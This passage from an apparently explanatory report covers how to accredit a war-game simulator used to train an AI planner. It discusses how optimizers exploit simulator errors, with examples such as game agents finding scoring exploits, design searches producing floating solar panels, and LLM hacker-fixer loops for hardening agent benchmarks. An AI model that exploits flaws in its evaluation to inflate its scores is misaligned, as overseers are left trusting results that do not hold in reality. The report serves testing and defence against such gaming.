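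With such evidence, officials could probably accredit the strait simulator for rejecting bad plans, and perhaps for training a planner, but they could not honestly accredit it for predicting the result of a war.

### Naming the planner in the intended use

A useful statement of the strait simulator's intended use would specify the planner, the plans it may try and how staff may use its scores. It might read: "Train version 3 of the planner, which may try up to 100,000 plans, to propose crossings for 40 transports against 60 launchers. Its plans may vary routes, departure times and the order of strikes, but may not use decoys. Staff may not report its scores as forecasts." A statement such as "Compare assault plans by the number of transports that arrive" would be less useful because it would cover both an officer with ten plans and a planner with a million.

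A larger search finds rarer errors in the simulator, so evidence that the simulator is safe for a search of 1,000 plans is weak evidence that it is safe for a search of 100,000. A planner that learns from its scores may find the same errors in fewer attempts, so the record should include the search method as well as the search budget.

The ban on decoys limits the planner to the kinds of plan for which validators have compared the simulator's results with reality. Developers can enforce the ban in software, but it may rule out a good plan, so officials should be able to lift it once someone has validated how the simulator models Red's response to decoys.

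The 2024 US Department of Defense (DoD) manual for operational tests already requires a version control plan for the simulation and a summary of its proper and improper uses. Extending both to the planner would take very little extra work. Testers would then know which planner their evidence has to cover, although this would not reveal errors in the simulator.

### Searching for exploits before approval

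Aviation offers a precedent for using a hostile search in an approval. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to look for failures in a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of collisions and tells them to climb or descend. The search controlled the simulated pilots' manoeuvres. It earned points for bringing two aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and lost points for relying on unlikely events.

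The search found such near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. Lee and colleagues gave the ACAS X developers their results, which contributed to the case for certifying the system.

Some of the near-collisions happened because a simulated pilot suddenly flew towards another aircraft. Real pilots would rarely do this, partly because ACAS X first alerts them to nearby traffic. The simulator left out the effect of those alerts.

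To find simulator exploits, testers could adapt another version of the method, which runs two simulators in parallel. Lee and colleagues used it to look for encounters that ended in a near-collision with ACAS X but not with the older system, TCAS. The search produced 27,000 simulated flights from 2,700 starting situations, and 28 of the flights contained such a near-collision. For a planner, testers could run the same plan in two different simulators and search for the largest difference in score. If the decoy plan landed 38 transports in one simulator and 10 in the other, the search would soon find it.

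Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that a stress-testing search tends to rediscover the same types of failure and to find accidents that no driver could have avoided. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge of driving into the search.

*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with an ice hockey video game. The researchers trained agents to score against a computer-controlled goalkeeper, and 20 separate runs all settled on one of two kinds of shot. They then trained a series of agents, each of which received no reward for shots that resembled its predecessors'. The first time they used this method, it found six exploits that human testers had previously found in sessions lasting hours.

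In the strait example, testers who had found the decoy plan could stop awarding points for decoys and search again. They would need to define "decoy" carefully to avoid missing variants of the plan. When the hockey agents found a way to score without shooting, the software at first missed it because it recorded only shots.

### Repairing the simulator and searching again

A simulator usually needs more than one repair. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) used a language model to search for better shapes for solar panels. The first designs appeared to be about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some included panels that floated in the air. They fixed this by penalising unsupported panels, but the search then found slivers less than a millimetre wide that let simulated light pass through solid material.

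Once they had repaired that fault too, the best design produced 2.9% more simulated energy than a human design with the same panel area. The gain was modest, but the search was still useful. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the same pattern in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, where agents learned to ride on boxes only after the researchers had fixed an earlier exploit that let agents run away forever.

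A reviewer can easily see that floating panels are impossible. But a launcher crew that stays put is physically possible, so the reviewer would need the film of Red's exercises, or some other knowledge of Red, to recognise the error.

Repairing a simulator can also break parts of it that worked. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) proposes repairing tests of AI agents with a loop of three language models. The first looks for an exploit, the second blocks it, and the third checks that a legitimate solution still passes. At the strait, a programmer who made the launchers drive off might accidentally make them impossible to hit on the road. Rerunning the staff's ordinary plans after the repair could reveal this.

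It is harder to show that a repair has worked. Fuchs and colleagues warn that a new search may take a different path and miss an exploit that still exists. Running the old agent again does not prove the repair worked either, because a small change in the goalkeeper can make the agent fail without removing the weakness. They rely on human testers to imitate the old exploit. In the strait example, testers would have to run the decoy plan on the repaired simulator with different numbers of boats and timings.

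### When can the search stop?

Fuchs and colleagues stopped one experiment after 30 rounds because the last 11 had produced only three strategies that scored often enough to count. That stopping rule is sensible for a game, but an accreditation official needs to know how much risk is left.

A simple rule would be to run the planner's search 60 times from fresh random starts, each with its full budget, and have experts examine the 60 winning plans. If at least 5% of searches ended in an exploit, the chance of finding none in 60 would be at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the rate is below 5%. This test would also take far less work than the 30,000 random checks in the earlier example of a rare flaw.

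The result would apply only to that planner, that budget and similar scenarios, and only to exploits that the experts could recognise. It would also depend on which plans the planner tends to produce. In the hockey game, 60 ordinary runs might all have found the same two shots, so testers should also run a search that rewards variety. Then they would know what the planner is likely to try next if a repair blocks its usual plan.

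Neither search can prove that no exploit exists. When the ACAS X search found no near-collision in an encounter, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

### A held-out simulator

A held-out simulator is one that was built separately and that the planner has never trained on. In the earlier 100-point example, a planner tried 10,000 plans and chose one that scored about 77 but was worth about 64. On a second simulator with equally large but unrelated errors, that plan would score about 64 on average, because the planner could not have picked it to exploit the second simulator's errors. The 13-point drop would show that the first score was inflated.

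If the second simulator repeated 80% of the first one's error on every plan, it would give the chosen plan about 75. Officials would see two scores that nearly agreed, but both would be more than ten points too high.

Tests of self-driving software give some idea of how often simulators disagree. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) tested three lane-keeping systems in three driving simulators. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same software stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. Only 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator also occurred in the others. Searching in two simulators at once raised the figure to 70%.

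More than half of the failures from the single-simulator searches may therefore have come from the simulator rather than the driving software. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure is real if all three simulators reproduce it. That is a reasonable way to sort failures, but it does not compare them with a real road. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) comes a little closer to reality by using a digital twin of a small physical vehicle, which is still a simulation but one that engineers match closely to a particular machine. Two simulators together predicted the digital twin's failures better than either did alone.

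Military simulators are likely to share more errors than these driving simulators. If the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which has the final say on foreign forces, wrongly believes that Red's crews stay put after firing, every American simulator that follows its guidance will contain the same mistake. Giving the DIA the final say prevents each office from inventing its own enemy, but it also makes an independent check harder. Even without DIA guidance, two teams that learned the same doctrine may make the same assumptions.

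An ally's simulator could help if the ally had its own intelligence. A second team could also build a Red model from the film alone, without seeing the official estimate. An easier option is to build a deliberately contrary simulator in which every crew drives off immediately. It does not have to be right, because if the decoy plan scores well in the official simulator and badly in the contrary one, officials know they must find out how long real crews stay.

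A held-out simulator becomes less useful each time its results affect the planner. If developers build ten planners and keep the one that does best on it, they are also selecting for a planner that benefits from the simulator's errors. Using it to search for differences between simulators has the same effect. DoD has a rule against validating a simulation with its own training data. A similar rule for planners would limit how often developers may see the held-out scores and would reserve at least one simulator for the final test.

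### Uncertain settings and penalties

Engineers can also train a planner on many versions of one simulator, as Muratore and colleagues did with their robots. For the strait, if engineers don't know how long Red's crews stay in place after firing, they might pick a random time between 5 and 60 minutes for each version.

That range includes the true value, but the planner could still choose the decoys. Blue's strikes take 20 minutes, so they arrive before the launchers leave in about 73% of the versions. The decoy plan landed 38 transports if the launchers stayed and 10 if they left, so it would average about 30, compared with 28 for the cautious plan. A planner that maximises the average would pick the decoys, but the real crews leave after five minutes, so the plan would land only 10.

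A planner that judged each plan by its result in the worst version of the simulator would choose the cautious plan. But if engineers make the range of versions wide enough, every plan fails in at least one of them, and the planner has no basis for choosing between plans. The range is therefore an assumption that validators need to check.

Another approach is to penalise plans where the simulator is unreliable. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, did this for simulators that engineers had trained on recorded data. MOPO subtracts a penalty from each simulated reward:

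penalised reward = simulated reward − λ × u

Here u is an estimate of how wrong the simulator may be about an action in a given situation, and λ sets how cautious the planner should be. MOReL instead ends the simulated run with a bad score when the planner enters a situation that the data do not cover. It detects such situations by training several models on the same data and checking where their predictions differ.

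Suppose engineers apply MOPO's idea to whole plans and use the difference between the scores from two versions of the strait simulator as u. The decoy plan's scores of 38 and 10 average 24 and differ by 28. With λ at 0.5, its penalised score is 24 − 0.5 × 28 = 10. The cautious plan's score stays at 28. But if the launchers don't move in either version, both predict that 38 transports will arrive under the decoy plan, and the penalty is zero.

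For a hand-written campaign model, it would therefore be safer to base the penalty on how far a plan departs from plans that validators have compared with reality. This would discourage decoys even if every version of the simulator scored them highly, but it would also discourage good new plans, which are one reason to use an AI planner.

In 2025, Sorokin and colleagues used a search that favored cases in which the simulators gave similar results. They also trained a separate program to predict when two simulators would disagree, so that testers could skip those runs. With this program, they found the first reproducible failure more efficiently. In an accreditation, though, the cases of disagreement may be the most worth keeping, because they show where the file lacks evidence.

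*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of self-driving vehicle research, separates studies that measure the gap between simulation and reality from those that reduce it, because the two make different claims. Random settings and penalties may reduce the harm from simulator errors, but an official cannot use them to determine how large the remaining errors are.

### Live tests of the winning plan's assumptions

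Nobody can test a campaign model's thousands of assumptions in the field, but a winning plan may depend heavily on just a few. Testers can find those few by changing one assumption at a time and seeing how the plan performs. The decoy plan destroys 48 of Red's 60 launchers in the original simulator.

| Change to the simulator | Launchers destroyed, on average | Where testers could get evidence |
|---|---|---|
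| Blue's missiles succeed 60% of the time instead of 80% | 36 | Live firings |
| Half of Red's crews ignore the decoys | 24 | Exercises, with Blue's own troops playing Red |
| Red's crews drive off within five minutes | 0 | Film of Red's exercises |
| Blue's strikes take 60 minutes instead of 20 | 48 | Timed exercises |

The crews' habits matter more than the accuracy of the missiles, so testers should watch the film before firing any missiles. The last row of the table is also a warning, because a strike on a mobile launcher should be less effective if it arrives 40 minutes later. An official who saw no change would have good reason to ask why.

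The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems suggests using simulation to predict how much testers would learn from each possible live test, then choosing the most efficient set. It also recommends early tests with small, cheap substitutes, although these may not behave like the full system. Blue could time its own soldiers driving trucks away from mock launchers, which would show how fast a crew can leave but not whether Red's crews would choose to leave.

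Live tests are most useful for approving a single plan. If the planner later proposes an attack on another coast, that plan may depend on different assumptions and need different tests. A ministry could avoid repeating expensive tests by keeping a shared record of their results, as long as the record includes the conditions of each test.

### The evidence from drone racing

Training in simulation can produce skills that work in the real world. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) presents Swift, a system that flies a small racing drone using only onboard sensors. Swift beat human champions in 15 of 25 races (Michigan Public, 2023). The contest was fairly even because the pilots flew drones of the same weight, shape and propulsion and had more than a week to practise.

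Swift, a drone-racing AI, learned to fly in a simulator, but its developers also needed real data. They used these data to estimate how the drone's sensing and motion differed from the simulation, according to *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a Tech Briefs engineering contest entry. They then added those differences to the simulator as random errors so that Swift could learn to cope with them.

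Swift still had trouble in conditions outside its training, such as overly bright room lighting, according to the University of Zurich's account of the project, published in translation by the Japanese research agency NEDO (2024). The AI pilots that later flew the X-62A fighter were also trained in simulation, with corrections from live flights.

These results are good evidence that simulator training can work. It worked here because engineers could fly the same machine at the same task, measure the errors and correct the simulator. At the strait, the Navy could do this for sailing and the Air Force for missile accuracy, but neither could do it for Red's response to a real invasion.

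### The rules for automated driving

Regulators already judge whether a simulation is credible enough to help approve an autonomous machine. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, let a manufacturer use results from a simulation it has shown to be credible. United Nations guidelines on testing automated driving take much the same approach.

Both assess five properties of a simulation:

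- **Capability:** what it can represent, and the risks of relying on it
- **Accuracy:** how well it reproduces real measurements
- **Correctness:** whether its data and calculations are sound
- **Usability:** the training and experience its users need
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions under assessment

The manufacturer has to describe the simulation's assumptions and limits, show how it verified the software, compare simulated results with physical tests, and estimate the uncertainty. A public authority assesses this evidence together with tests of the real vehicle.

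Most of this would fit an American accreditation file without much change. One useful difference is that the EU rules require a separate authority to judge the manufacturer's evidence, whereas under the Pentagon's general instruction the service that wants to use a simulation also accredits it.

The comparison fails for live data. A manufacturer can drive a car round the same bend on a test track a hundred times and collect more data after the car goes on sale. The UN guidelines include this later monitoring in the evidence. A navy may never make even one contested crossing of the strait, and if it did, Red would learn from it before the next one.

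A campaign model that passed checks similar to those for a driving simulator would not necessarily be as reliable. Red would try to discover how the planner works and make it fail, whereas other drivers, even careless or aggressive ones, do not usually try to do this to a car's software. A planner also has more freedom than a car, which mainly chooses how to steer, brake and accelerate. Even for lane-keeping, Sorokin and colleagues found that separate simulators often disagreed.

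### Draft criteria for the strait

The draft criteria below apply to a planner that tries up to 100,000 plans. The numbers are examples, and an actual accreditation authority would have to justify its own.

| Intended use | Criterion | Evidence needed | Could testers get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject plans | Simulated crossing times are within 15 minutes of real ones | The Navy's sailing records | Yes |
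| Reject plans | The simulator rejects all of 60 test plans that are short of fuel | Plans with deliberate faults, and records of fuel use | Yes |
| Reject plans | It rejects none of 60 crossings that ships completed in exercises | Exercise records | Yes, if there are enough exercises |
| Train the planner | Simulated crews leave their firing positions as quickly as real ones, to within one minute | Film of Red's exercises | Yes, for peacetime habits |
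| Train the planner | Experts find no exploit among the winning plans of 60 fresh searches | Computing time and expert review | Yes, for exploits they can recognise |
| Train the planner | Winning plans also beat the staff's own plan in a held-out simulator | A second simulator with a separately built Red | Partly, because it may share errors |
| Train the planner | Simulated crews respond to Blue's tactics as real crews would | Intelligence, exercises and expert opinion | Only in small part |
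| Predict the result | At least 90% of forecasts are within five transports of the real number | Many real crossings under fire | No |

Testers could use ordinary records to show that the simulator meets the criteria for rejecting plans, provided that it rejects them only for reasons such as fuel, distance and loading time. If it rejected none of the 60 successful crossings, it would probably wrongly reject fewer than 5% of similar crossings. Losing too many ships to Red's simulated missiles would not be a valid reason for rejecting a plan under these criteria.

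Accrediting a simulator for training is harder to decide. The simulator could meet the criteria for the crews' movements and for fresh searches, and still be wrong about how Red would respond to a new tactic. An official could reasonably accept it with limitations for a planner used in research or exercises, as long as the planner avoided tactics that nobody had validated. Fielding the planner would require stronger evidence, because it could have learned habits that work only against the simulated enemy.

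A campaign simulator cannot be validated as a predictor because there are too few real wars to test it against, and no statistical method can make up for that. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of its forecasts fall within five transports of the actual figure, testers would need 29 real crossings without a miss. If only 90% of forecasts were that accurate, the chance of 29 successes in a row would be about 4.7% (0.9²⁹). Red would also have to fight the same way in every crossing. A campaign meets few of the conditions that Hodges and Dewar set out for testing predictions.

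Officials could still accredit the simulator to predict parts of the crossing, such as how long loading will take. The danger is that someone might combine these predictions with an untested model of Red and present the result as a forecast of the battle.

### Does retraining void the approval?

Retraining changes which plans the planner chooses, so it should void the evidence about those plans. Most of the evidence about the simulator is still valid, because retraining does not change how fast the ships sail.

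| Change | Evidence that is still valid | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the planner | Sailing records, missile firings and the film | The 60 searches and the held-out test |
| Staff give it a larger search budget | The same | The 60 searches, with the new budget |
| Programmers repair the simulator | Evidence about the parts they did not touch | The staff's ordinary plans, old exploits and the 60 searches |
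| Red gets faster launchers | Sailing records and Blue's missile accuracy | Crew behaviour and every test that depended on it |

If the retrained planner's winning plans depend on an untested assumption, officials should also require a new live test or prohibit those plans.

A white paper on defence software, *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), similarly calls for verification and validation throughout a system's life, with evidence built up through software tests, hardware tests and finally real-world trials. It also calls for ways to determine which simulated failures are likely to happen in reality. Developers can find this out for a drone by flying it, but for a campaign planner they can do so only for the parts of a plan that they can try out.

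Continuous checking should not become automatic approval. A computer can rerun the searches overnight, but people still have to examine the winning plans. If each plan took half a day to examine, 60 plans would take one expert 30 working days, or a team of five six days. A ministry could manage that for a new version every month or two, but not for a planner that learned every night, so developers would have to hold back the changes and release them in batches.

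### What would it cost?

The searches are probably the least demanding part. Sixty searches of 100,000 plans each would need 6 million simulated crossings. At the speeds DARPA reports for SCEPTER, one computer could finish them in 10 to 100 days, and ten computers could finish them in 1 to 10 days. Fuchs and colleagues ran their longest hockey search in 48 hours on a single PC.

A detailed simulator would be slower, but testers could look for exploits in a fast one first. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, did this for automated vehicles. They found failures in a simple simulator and then adapted them to a detailed one, which took far fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching there from the start. This method may miss exploits that exist only in the detailed simulator.

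A held-out simulator would cost much more to build and would need its own upkeep and data. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists high initial costs and limited access to companies' software among the drawbacks of simulation. A ministry that wanted independent testers to run a contractor's planner would therefore have to secure access to the software in the contract. Complex simulators can also take a long time, and the F-35's Joint Simulation Environment received accreditation nearly six years after its original deadline.

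Spending that much on a planner that only checks fuel would make little sense. The general instruction already lets officials match the effort to the risk. Sailing records and a few hundred test plans might be enough for the fuel checker. A planner that proposes where to land an army would justify a held-out simulator and live tests, which would still cost much less than losing the transports.

### Is it enough to tailor the existing rules?

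There is a good case that the Pentagon does not need a new accreditation system. The existing templates could hold the planner's version, its search budget and the results of an exploit search. ACAS X shows that regulators can accept this kind of search as evidence without creating a separate form of approval. Tailoring the existing process also keeps the decision close to the people who understand the intended use, which Davis and Blumenthal preferred to central accreditation.

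The opposing view is that the extra documents would give a false impression of rigour. A file might record 60 clean searches, agreement between two simulators and several successful live tests, and still depend on a guess about what Red would do in a war. A commander who saw the word "accredited" might treat the simulated score as a forecast. On this view, no file could justify using the simulator to predict a campaign, and a longer file might make that misuse more likely.

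Both arguments are right, but about different uses. Tailored rules can support accrediting a simulator for a fuel check and may support it for limited training, but if applied honestly, they should lead officials to refuse accreditation for prediction. DoD's manual for operational tests already says that missing live data may prevent accreditation, so officials don't need a new principle to refuse it.

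The general instruction, which covers staffs that compare war plans, does not require anyone to search for exploits or examine the plans that win. An office in a hurry could therefore accredit the strait simulator based on its average accuracy and give it to a planner that tries a million plans. The department could close much of that gap by requiring testers to run the search before officials accredit a simulator for automated search, and to report which plans won and what those plans depended on.
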